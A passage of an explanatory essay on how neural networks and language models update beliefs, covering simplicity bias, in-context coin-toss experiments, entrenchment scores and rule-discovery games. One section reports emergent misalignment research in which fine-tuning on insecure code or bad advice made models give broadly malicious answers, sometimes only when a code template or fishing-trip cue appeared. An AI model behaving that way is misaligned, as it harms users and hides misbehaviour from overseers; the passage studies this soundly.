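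The amount of data and the size of the network also affect whether it memorises exceptions. In one series with 30 per cent corruption and an added layer that rescales the neurons' outputs, the network memorised the exceptions when it trained on 40 per cent of the pairs, memorised only some of them at 50 per cent and dropped them at 80 per cent. Even without weight decay, the 500-neuron network dropped some exceptions when it had plenty of data, but a network ten times as wide did not. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to the wider network's greater capacity for memorising, so a network may drop exceptions partly because it has too little capacity to memorise them.

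Doshi and colleagues varied the corruption from 0 to 90 per cent and the training share from 10 to 90 per cent of the pairs. At very high corruption, or with very little data, the networks memorised all their training pairs and did no better than chance on new ones. Even in the hardest case, with a tenth of the pairs and 90 per cent corruption, the rule would save an ideal learner about 200 bits, probably more than it takes to state the rule. These networks failed to find a simple rule that their data supported, which is the opposite of keeping a simple rule too long.

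The findings carry over only partly to other networks. Transformers, deeper networks and a network trained on handwritten digits with corrupted labels all needed weight decay to drop the exceptions completely. In the digit network, another common method, switching off random neurons during training, made predictions worse. Doshi and colleagues corrupted answers at random in every experiment, so ignoring the corrupted answers was harmless. If every sum involving the number 7 had been off by one, a short extra clause in the rule could have covered all the exceptions, and dropping them would have been a mistake.

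### When a simple feature leaves nothing to learn

A network can also miss a more complex rule because a simple one already gives the right answers. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and four co-authors trained a network on images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Either part was enough to determine the label, but the network used only the digit. Shuffling the digits between images reduced its accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference.

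The usual training method helps to explain this. It changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error. With the standard error measure for classification, the size of each change includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives to the correct label. This factor starts at about 0.5. Once the network has learned to use the digit and p has reached 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the part of the network that might recognise vehicles learns 50 times more slowly from each example, an effect called gradient starvation.

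A Bayesian learner whose only candidates are "the digit determines the label" and "the vehicle determines the label" switches to the vehicle rule as soon as one reliable example contradicts the digit rule, however much simpler the digit rule is. A network that never learned to recognise vehicles must first learn to do so, and the time this takes depends on how hard vehicles are to recognise, not on the prior odds.

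Contrary examples strongly affect such a network when they appear in training. If the network gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99, the factor for that example is 0.99, which is 99 times as large as for an example it gets right with the same confidence. The simple feature therefore blocks learning mainly when the training data contain few or no exceptions to it. The first exceptions then appear after training, when the network's weights no longer change.

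*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes a prior over solutions that penalises extreme simplicity on hard problems. It argues that if a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution probably relies on some superficial feature of the training data. The method first trains a small network that can learn only simple solutions. If this network does well, the data probably contain a shortcut, and its results can also help set the weight of each example when training a larger network.

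Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network trained on a long series of tasks can gradually become worse at learning anything new because some of its neurons stop responding to any input or its weights grow too large. This can happen whether or not the earlier tasks had simple rules. An experimenter can test for it by giving the network an unrelated task, which the network should learn slowly if it has lost plasticity but normally if only a simple feature is holding it back.

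### Narrow bad advice and broad misbehaviour

A similar question arises when developers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

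Such training data contain only code, so two hypotheses fit them equally well. The general one is "give harmful answers", and the narrow one is "write insecure code but otherwise behave well". Which one the model learns depends on which is easier to learn. The narrow hypothesis needs an extra condition, which should make it longer to state.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same spread after fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. They then looked for patterns of internal activity that had become stronger. The most important one was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misbehaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced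 misbehaviour. They suggest that GPT-4o learned many such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens one of them because this makes the bad advice more probable.

This would make the general solution short relative to what the model already contains. A network never trained on text about villains might need many bits to specify one, while GPT-4o only has to strengthen a pattern it already has. Description length here depends on the pre-trained model, just as it earlier depended on the choice of universal computer. Work by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others fits this account. In 2025 they reproduced the effect in much smaller models and with changes to a single matrix of weights. In 2026 Soligo and others argued that broad misbehaviour is easier to induce than misbehaviour confined to one task, and that the two correspond to separate directions in the model's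 internal activity, with the broad one as the default.

Examples of good behaviour elsewhere are evidence against the general hypothesis. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in a training set of fixed size. Mild misbehaviour appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75 per cent of the code was. They also gave the model trained on insecure code 35 further training steps, with four correct examples in each. This reduced its misbehaviour to 0.1 per cent when the examples were secure code and to 0.5 per cent when they were correct health advice. The health advice contradicted the general hypothesis but not the narrow one, and the model that received it remained more likely to write insecure code.

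In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that misbehaviour can survive such evidence in another form. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested GPT-4o on the usual questions, first alone and then with an instruction to fill in a template like those in the code examples.

| Fine-tuning of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | The same questions with a code template |
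|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |

With the template, the model misbehaved on many topics, not only in its code. Despite the good conversations in its training data, it had learned a rule between the broad and narrow hypotheses, roughly "give harmful answers when the prompt looks like a programming task". The data did not rule this out because they contained no good answers to ordinary questions in a code template. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It never misbehaved on the ordinary questions, but when they changed the road trip in a remark about being bored to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers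 were misaligned.

The table also shows a departure from Bayes' rule. In the last row, the network was trained on 6,000 insecure examples and then 10,000 good ones, so about 38 per cent of the data were insecure. When the two kinds were mixed, 20 per cent insecure data was enough to produce misaligned answers more than 50 times as often. A Bayesian who treats the examples as independent draws reaches the same beliefs whatever their order. Fine-tuning evidently gives later examples more influence, so a network can change its behaviour quickly after new evidence without having weighed that evidence against the old.

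An innocent explanation for the bad examples changes the outcome in a similar way. Betley and others had found no broad misbehaviour when the user in those examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this on ordinary questions for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. But when the question came with a similar remark about preparing a class, 7.1 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

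Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that fine-tuning teaches a single general hypothesis. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to those examples. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misbehaviour on the standard questions by about half on average.

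They also found that, in one model, bad medical and bad financial advice produced very similar internal directions (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), while bad medical advice and insecure code produced unrelated ones (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all bad data lead to one general solution.

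One weakness of the correlation is that, for three of the four kinds of data, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended and so left more room for a harmful answer. But for insecure code, Li and colleagues found no link between nearness and open-endedness, and the correlation still held. If misbehaviour spreads by similarity, good examples would suppress it mainly on prompts similar to them and leave it in place on prompts similar to the bad examples, as happened with the code template and the fishing trip.

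## How far evidence in the prompt moves a language model

A language model can also respond to evidence in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. The size of each revision is easier to measure here than in fine-tuning, because an experimenter can show one model the same evidence in several forms, add the same new observations to each, and compare every answer with the one Bayes' rule gives.

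### Equal predictions with unequal weight

A forecast alone does not show how much new evidence it would take to change it. Suppose two learners start out considering every possible rate of heads for a coin equally likely. One then sees one head in two tosses and the other sees 20 heads in 40, so both give the next toss a 50 per cent chance of heads. If it lands heads, the first learner's forecast for the following toss rises to 60 per cent and the second's only to 51 per cent.

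*Same Answer, Different Future* measures this second quantity in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each prompt describes a coin whose tosses are independent and whose chance of heads is fixed but unknown. The experimenters then set the model's belief in one of six ways.

| Way of setting the belief | What the model receives | What the belief should be worth |
|---|---|---|
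| Record | the full list of up to 64 tosses | as many tosses as the list contains |
| Summary | only the numbers of heads and tails | the same number of tosses |
| Told rate | a rate reported by a source that was right 95 or 55 per cent of the time | depends on the source, and little once the tosses contradict it |
| Instruction | an order to assume a certain rate | no number of tosses should change it |
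| Steering | a short record, plus a pattern added to the model's internal activity | the same as the short record |
| Transplant | a short record, with internal activity copied from the end of a long one | the same as the long record |

Next they add m new tosses, usually 16, of which 25 or 75 per cent are heads, and ask for an estimate of the coin's rate. Over many such prompts they fit the equation

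$$\text{new estimate} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in the new tosses. The slope a measures how much of the old belief remains, and S measures how strongly the new tosses pull. The belief's weight, in tosses, is

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

If a learner starts by treating all rates as equally likely, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones give a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64. If the learner's prior is as strong as 100 earlier tosses, the slopes are 64/180 and 16/180, and w is still 64. A stronger prior shrinks both slopes by the same factor, which cancels in w.

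The formula therefore distinguishes a strong starting belief from an update of the wrong size. The models' starting beliefs differed greatly in strength. With no earlier evidence in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's estimates moved as slowly as if it had already seen 887 tosses, and Qwen3.8-27B's moved as if it had seen about seven.

The experimenters asked for the estimate in two ways, as the number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the probability of heads on the next toss. Both questions have the same correct answer. The table shows how much weight five of the nine models gave to 64 tosses, and every entry should be 64.

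| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, a record of 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new tosses, and a summary counted as much as 9 to 151. The records always counted for too little, so on this evidence new tosses changed the models' answers too easily. The summaries counted for too little in some cases and too much in others. Larger models did no better, with weights off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest and 2.1 in the six with up to 32 billion parameters.

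The experimenters also made a simpler comparison that needs no equation. They chose records and summaries of 64 tosses after which a model's estimates of the next toss differed by no more than two percentage points, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose estimate moved equally far in both cases.

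Even the layout of the new evidence mattered. After a record of 64 tosses, 16 new ones should shift Llama-3.1-8B's forecast of the next toss with a slope of 0.20. The slope was 0.36 when the new tosses were on a separate line and zero when they were at the end of the same line as the record.

### Why no prior over rates explains the gap

For a coin that lands heads at rate θ, a particular record of n tosses with k heads has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. The probability of a summary that gives only k and n is the same expression multiplied by the number of ways to order the tosses, which does not depend on θ. The record and the summary therefore favour any rate over any other by the same number of bits. Whatever prior a learner puts on the rates, it must hold the same beliefs after seeing either one and respond to every later toss in the same way.

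This also applies to the simplicity-weighted prior over computable rates. A learner with that prior might keep favoring simple rates such as 1/2, so its belief after 64 tosses need not carry the weight of exactly 64 tosses, but the record and the summary would still carry the same weight as each other.

This argument may not apply to a learner that distrusts the prompt. Solomonoff's learner, for example, gives some weight to programs in which the order of the tosses follows a pattern, and a record shows that order while a summary omits it. The results with written reasoning make this an unlikely explanation for the models' behaviour. When three of them reasoned in writing before answering the next-toss question, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. When the same models answered directly, they gave records a weight of 17 to 30 and summaries 16 to 107. If suspicion of hidden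 patterns had caused the gap, reasoning would have had to remove that suspicion. Instead, in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, the model's reasoning added the old and new counts and calculated one proportion from the total. When a model miscounted, its answer usually followed the miscount, as in 179 of 183 such cases for Qwen3.8-27B.

*Same Answer, Different Future* proposes that language models store no tally of the evidence behind a belief, but recover what they can from the text each time they answer. A test on Llama-3.1-8B supports this. The experimenters let the model process all 64 tosses normally, then blocked later parts of the prompt from drawing on the first 48. The belief kept only 29 per cent of its weight, although the model had processed the last 16 tosses with access to the first 48.

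Steering gave a similar result in the two models with 8 billion parameters. It produced about the same forecast as a real record, but after 16 new tosses at most 12 per cent of the effect remained in one model and 24 per cent in the other, compared with 42 and 43 per cent for real records. An equally long passage about a library left the steered forecast in place. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the steered forecast lasted at least as well as one from a real record. Copying internal activity from a long record into a short one added no weight in that model.

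Only the open-weight models showed no improvement with size. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 66, whether the prompt presented them as a record or a summary. GPT-6 Sol gave records a weight of 67 to 72 but summaries only 39 to 49. Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off, and it produced a median of 156 reasoning tokens, so its good result may depend on counting in the same way.

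Resistance to evidence was clearest when the prompt stated how often a coin lands heads. Suppose a source that is right 95 per cent of the time reports that a coin lands heads 25 per cent of the time, and the learner then sees 12 heads in 16 tosses. If all rates are equally likely when the source is wrong, Bayes' rule cuts the probability that the source is right from 95 per cent to about 1 per cent. When asked about the next 100 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the stated rate at all. When asked about the next toss, it gave the stated rate as much weight as 54 tosses. The evidence and the prior were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference. Three other models that reasoned before answering gave the stated rate only as much weight as 3 to 9 tosses.

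### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Before these experiments, researchers already disagreed about whether in-context learning follows Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, proposed a test for data whose order carries no information. After 50 tosses of a coin, for example, a learner should give the 51st and 75th tosses the same chance of heads. If it generates tosses 51 to 74 from its own forecasts and then predicts the 75th, the prediction should on average match the one it would have made without them. A model fails the test if the tosses it generated shift its average prediction.

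One example is a drug trial with results from 50 of 100 patients. A company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 results and uses the completed data to decide whether to continue. If the model's forecasts drift as it fills in results, the decision may depend on which patient it fills in first.

Falck and colleagues tested older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more common when the models generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with added data than a Bayesian's would.

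Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The conclusion is fair for data of this kind, but their test cannot rule out every Bayesian learner. A Bayesian learner that suspects a pattern may rightly expect different things at different positions, as the Solomonoff learner did after the white raven at position 1,001. Long runs also give small faults many chances to occur. A model with a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step would make at least one in 63 per cent of 100-step runs. Falck and colleagues recognise this problem and rely mainly on shorter runs.

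A Bayesian formula can nevertheless describe some in-context behaviour very closely. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of someone saying yes or no to statements in the manner of a certain personality, such as a narcissist. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in the same manner. Their formula is

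log-odds of the personality = starting log-odds + effect of steering + evidence from N examples

with the evidence growing in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$. Its predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

The formula explains why a model can respond little to dozens of examples and then change its answer abruptly, as the probability did in the earlier table, where one hypothesis had a 20-bit lead. In this account, steering changes only the starting odds. A simplicity-weighted prior would also affect those odds, and would shift the point at which the model changes its answer.

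The exponent α is harder to reconcile with simple Bayesian updating. Bigelow and colleagues found that the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so each example moves the log-odds less than the one before. With two fully specified hypotheses and independent examples, Bayesian updating would give 100 examples on average 100 times the evidence of one. If α were 1/2, they would provide only ten times as much.

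These shrinking steps might still be reasonable. In this model, the alternative to the personality is a family of hypotheses covering every other way of answering. Some of these hypotheses also fit the examples and gain weight within the family as examples accumulate, so each new example favors the personality less. A suspicion that all the examples share a biased source would also shrink the steps. The close fit doesn't show whether the steps are reasonable, because many updating rules produce similar S-shaped curves. The result is weaker than the one for small transformers trained on Markov chains, where researchers knew the prior and could calculate the correct prediction.

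### When a model's present belief predicts its next step

Most questions do not come with a correct Bayesian answer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a property that holds for any prior: a rational learner cannot expect its own belief to move in a particular direction, because it should already have made any change it expects.

Suppose a learner gives a claim a probability of 60 per cent and awaits a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. The learner expects a positive result with a probability of 56 per cent, which would raise its probability for the claim to 85.7 per cent. It expects a negative result with a probability of 44 per cent, which would lower its probability for the claim to 27.3 per cent. Weighted by the chance of each result, these two revised probabilities average 60 per cent, the same as before the test. Statisticians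 call a quantity a martingale when its expected next value equals its current value.

For a large set of questions, He and colleagues compare the belief a model expresses at one point in its reasoning, $b_{\text{prior}}$, with the change that follows, Δb:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, two beliefs of 80 and 20 per cent move apart by 6 percentage points in one step. If the gap kept growing by 10 per cent per step, it would increase from 60 points to 97 in five steps.

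The six models tested were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and from decisions on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each passage of reasoning from 0 to 1. Each model worked with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically and with an instruction to keep to its first opinion, which makes 18 combinations of model and instruction for each kind of question.

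| Kind of question | Average score per reasoning step | Positive scores, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 18 |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | 18 |
| Conference papers | 0.057 | 15 |

He et al. give 0.086 for conference papers, but that is the average of the scores' absolute values. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, none of the 18 scores was distinguishable from zero.

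No prior can cause entrenchment in a learner that follows Bayes' rule and whose probabilities match the world. Even if the learner is 99.9999 per cent sure of a simple hypothesis, it should expect its confidence after seeing new evidence to be, on average, the same as its confidence now.

The matching matters, however, because the average in the martingale property uses the learner's own probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to claims that are true 80 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent to claims that are true 20 per cent of the time. Good reasoning would tend to raise the first probability and lower the second. The score would then be positive even though the model had weighed the evidence correctly and its only error was to start too close to 50 per cent. Good reasoning from such a start should improve accuracy, but higher scores went with less accurate forecasts,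 which counts against this as the full explanation. For conference papers, He and colleagues found no link between score and accuracy.

Another puzzle is that all three negative scores came from models told to keep to their first opinion, which should have made entrenchment worse. The experiments add no new evidence from outside, so the scores measure how far its own reasoning moves a model toward a view, not how it would respond to a contrary result.

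### Steps that are too large for the evidence

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) show models evidence that includes contrary results. They built 96,000 hypotheses, such as "drug D raises the activity of gene G in cancer cell line C", from published biological data. Half of the hypotheses are true. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each result it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. It does not see the experiment that settles the question.

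On average, each model raised its probability after a supporting result, lowered it after a contrary result and changed it little after an inconclusive one.

To test whether the model's shifts in belief were the right size, Igoe and colleagues measured each shift in log-odds and compared it with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, which gives a slope β. If β is 1, a shift of three bits towards a hypothesis goes with odds of truth that are eight times as high. If β is below 1, the shifts are too large, and multiplying each by β would correct them on average. The researchers compared beliefs with similar starting points, so a mistaken prior does not distort the result.

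Every model had a β below 1, meaning that it overreacted to the evidence. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest β, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less. Both ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their average squared error was no better than if they had always answered 50 per cent. This was partly because their probabilities were too low overall, which means that their starting odds were poor too.

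A preference for short hypotheses could hardly cause this, since all the hypotheses in a field have the same sentence form and nearly the same length. A more plausible cause is that models misjudge how relevant the evidence is. A result from another cell line is strong evidence only if the two lines respond alike, so a model that overestimates their similarity will update too much. On the drug data, most models gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect on all genes, which are only indirect evidence about the gene in question.

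Igoe and colleagues gave models the same results in different orders and found that some results moved the models' beliefs more when they came first, although the order carried no information. Overestimating the relevance of the results would not explain this effect. The effect was small, at most 0.34 bits among the models they trained themselves, and written reasoning reduced it by about 0.17 bits.

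In the coin experiments, when the rate of heads changed halfway through a list of 100 tosses written out in prose, the three smallest models based their next forecast almost entirely on the last 50. A learner that assumed a fixed rate would weigh both halves equally, but one that noticed the change would be right to favour the second half. Order effects therefore depend on the task and are not a general bias toward early evidence.

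Training removed much of the overreaction. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to state probabilities and rewarded it with

$$r = 1 - (p - \theta)^2$$

where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if not. A model earns the highest average reward by stating the probability that the evidence supports. The version that answered without written reasoning reached a β of 0.89, the only one whose margin of error included 1. The same training also made the model more consistent when it saw a supporting and a contrary result together. Before training, its response to such a pair differed from the sum of its responses to each by 2.5 bits, and afterwards by less than a third of a bit.

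The version with the most accurate forecasts still overreacted to individual results. It had a component that outputs a number directly instead of text, and its average squared error was 0.177, compared with 0.25 for constant guessing. But its β was only 0.41, and it also had the 0.34-bit order effect. Checking only the accuracy of its final answers would not have revealed the overreaction.

The models' training also transferred only partly to a new field. A version trained on two of the three fields kept its probabilities on the right scale in the third, but ranked the hypotheses there much less well. It may simply have learned to centre its answers on 50 per cent, since half of the hypotheses in every field are true.

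### Do language models choose the simplest explanation?

These tests all measure how far evidence moves a model. To attribute resistance to a simplicity-weighted prior, we would also need evidence that language models have such a prior when they propose explanations. Sun and Saparov (2025) tested this with small fictional worlds in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*. A model might read that Amy, Jerry and Pamela are dalpists, an invented kind of creature, and that all three are rainy. It then has to suggest hypotheses that explain these observations. "Dalpists are rainy" explains them in one statement, while repeating the observations takes three statements.

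In harder worlds, kinds contain other kinds, up to four levels deep, and several facts are missing at once. Sun and Saparov count an answer as valid if it explains every observation and as simplest if it exactly matches the missing facts. They also score an answer's economy by dividing the average number of observations each of its hypotheses helps to explain by the same average for the simplest answer. If the simplest answer has three hypotheses that each help to explain three observations, an answer with five hypotheses that help to explain three, three, two, one and one observations averages two per hypothesis and scores 2/3.

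The table shows how the models performed without worked examples when several facts were missing. Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Levels | Facts given, on average | Hypotheses to find, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.0 | accuracy above 80% |
| 2 | 14 | 3.5 | below 50%, except for GPT-4o |
| 3 | 26 | 4.6 | lower still |
| 4 | 47 | 6.6 | at least 20% of answers valid, very few of them the simplest |

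GPT-5.4 and o3, two reasoning models from OpenAI, did much better. Their answers were often almost all valid in the easier worlds. But here too, fewer answers were the simplest than were valid, and the share of simplest answers fell faster as the worlds became deeper.

In some of the typical mistakes, models restated single observations or added a separate rule for a subgroup that a general rule already covered, which is the opposite of clinging to a broad rule. Earlier, GPT-4 had preferred "copy the first digit" to a more complex rule that fitted its examples equally well, so a preference for simple rules can appear when both candidates are easy to see. In Sun and Saparov's deeper worlds, a model must first find the general rule among dozens of facts. A model that fails to state the rule may never have considered it, so the failure is weak evidence about the model's prior.

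After Sun and Saparov fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on puzzles of this kind, it gave the simplest answer 11 percentage points more often in worlds with one level, but only 1.5 points more often in worlds with four. This suggests that the model's problem was not just a weak preference for short explanations, since the examples should then have helped more in the four-level worlds.

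## Whether language models drop a refuted rule in discovery games

In a discovery game, the model has to look for evidence itself instead of being given it, as in the coin and gene experiments. It may therefore keep a false rule because it never tries the test that would refute it, or it may see the refuting result and keep the rule anyway. Only the second is a failure to revise, and a success rate alone does not distinguish the two.

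### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known game of this kind comes from a psychology study, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to find it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The students proposed triples, wrote down why they chose each one, and were told whether it fitted. They announced a rule when they felt sure of it, and could carry on if they were wrong.

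Six students announced the correct rule on their first try. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up by two. These 22 had tried 3.7 triples on average, compared with 8 for the six, and few of their triples conflicted with the reasons they had written down. The ratio of conflicting to fitting triples averaged 0.24 for the 22 and 1.79 for the six.

After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, ten of the 22 gave the correct rule at their next announcement. In 16 of 31 cases, however, the next triple a student tried still fitted the rejected rule. These students may not have been clinging to the rule, since a triple such as 12, 8, 4 fits "equal gaps" but can also test whether the order matters. There is clearer evidence that three students kept a rejected rule, because they announced it again in different words. One had said that the numbers ascend in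 regular steps, and then said that the third number exceeds the second by as much as the second exceeds the first. Wason compared this to magic, where people blame a failed spell on its wording.

### Which tests can refute which guesses

Psychologists took Wason's result as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that testing triples that fit one's guess is often a good way to refute it. Whether such a triple can refute the guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. The table uses "increasing by two" as the guess.

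| True rule | The guess is | Fits the guess but gets a no | Breaks the guess but gets a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | impossible | 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | partly overlapping | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1, 3, 5 | impossible |

A player whose guess is too narrow can try 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24 and hear yes every time. The guess and the true rule both predict each yes with certainty, so the answers give no evidence for one over the other. Even a perfect Bayesian who ran only these tests would never switch from the guess to the true rule, so the player's mistake is in the choice of tests.

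In the 2-4-6 task, a player can easily refute a guess that is too broad by trying enough triples that fit it. Children who hear only correct sentences can't refute an overly broad grammar this way, because those sentences can never contradict it.

Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a guess when the player does not know how it relates to the truth. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose the guess covers about the same share. The guess then wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out, and

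$$\frac{P(\text{refutation from a case inside the guess})}{P(\text{refutation from a case outside it})} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a doctor's rule for identifying them picks out 1 per cent of people, half of whom don't have it. Examining someone the rule picks out refutes it half the time, while examining someone else refutes it about once in 200 times. For rare properties, then, checking cases that fit the rule is more likely to show that it is wrong than checking cases that don't.

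Wason's task is an exception because the guess covers far fewer triples than the rule does. About one in six triples from a large range fits the rule of increasing order, but hardly any fit the guess of going up by exactly two. So testing mostly triples that fit the guess is a fault only where the guess is too narrow, and researchers have to show that it is before they can call language models biased.

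### Guessing a category from three examples

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi designed the game in *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) to put players in this position. They used words instead of numbers, partly because language models have very likely read about the original task. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal" or "body part", and the player sees three items from a narrower category inside it. On each of up to 20 turns, the player either tests three new items and states its current guess, or announces an answer. A separate copy of the same model judges whether all three items fit the hidden rule.

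Twelve models played 100 games each. The instruction-tuned models, which answer without reasoning at length, solved between 33 and 41 per cent of their games. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B solved 68 per cent, but two small models solved only 12 and 21 per cent. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the differences between the models matter more than their exact solve rates.

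The instruction-tuned models tested items that fitted their guesses 66 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.2-Chat. A regression on all 1,200 games predicts a success rate of 88 per cent for a typical player that always tests items outside its guess, and 10 per cent for one that never does. Some of this gap probably reflects the difficulty of the categories, because models did worst when the rule was "artifact" and also ran the most tests that fitted their guesses in those games.

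Bertolazzi and colleagues then had another model label how each guess related to the true rule. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the test turns. Tests refuted the current guess on 59 per cent of turns for GPT-OSS-20B and on 18 per cent for Llama-4-Maverick. In successful games, the guesses mostly stayed inside the true category and widened until they matched it. The share of guesses that only partly overlapped the true category was higher in failed games, by 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Chat. In 92 per cent of that model's failed games, at least one guess was about spelling, syllables or some other feature of the words.

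These figures describe the guesses over whole games, so they do not show what a model did on the turn after a refutation. Two complete games by GPT-5.2-Chat give some idea of this. In one, the rule is "artifact", meaning anything man-made, and the starting items are a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model guesses devices with coils. It widens the guess to electrical components when a capacitor, a resistor and a diode also fit the rule, and then to physical objects when a gear, a spring and a pulley fit too. Up to this point it has dropped each refuted guess immediately.

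The model guesses "physical objects", which is too broad, and after it is told that this is wrong, it turns to rules about syllables and letters. On turn 13 it proposes that every item contains the letter "o", although "relay" does not. On turn 19 it proposes "countable nouns", although it has already received a no for apple, mountain and table, for rock, tree and river, and for cat, dog and bird. The model gives up old guesses readily enough but does not check new ones against earlier answers, which had already refuted both of these rules.

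In the other game, the rule is "body part" and the model's answer, "sensory organs or sensory receptors", is wrong. Its guess two turns later, "structures specifically involved in sensory perception", is nearly the same rule, as with Wason's three students. But this time it tests a heart, a kidney and a lung. All three fit, and its next answer is correct. Two games cannot show how common either pattern is. Bertolazzi and colleagues mention that stronger models sometimes reached the right rule and then abandoned it, which is the opposite of resisting revision.

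### Counting the tests that contradict a guess

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, kept Wason's number triples but used 16 rules in their main test, such as "descending", "all odd" and "all cube numbers". Each starting triple fit four of the rules, and each of those four was the hidden rule in a separate game. For 45 rounds, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple. It learned whether each triple fit the rule but never whether a guess was right.

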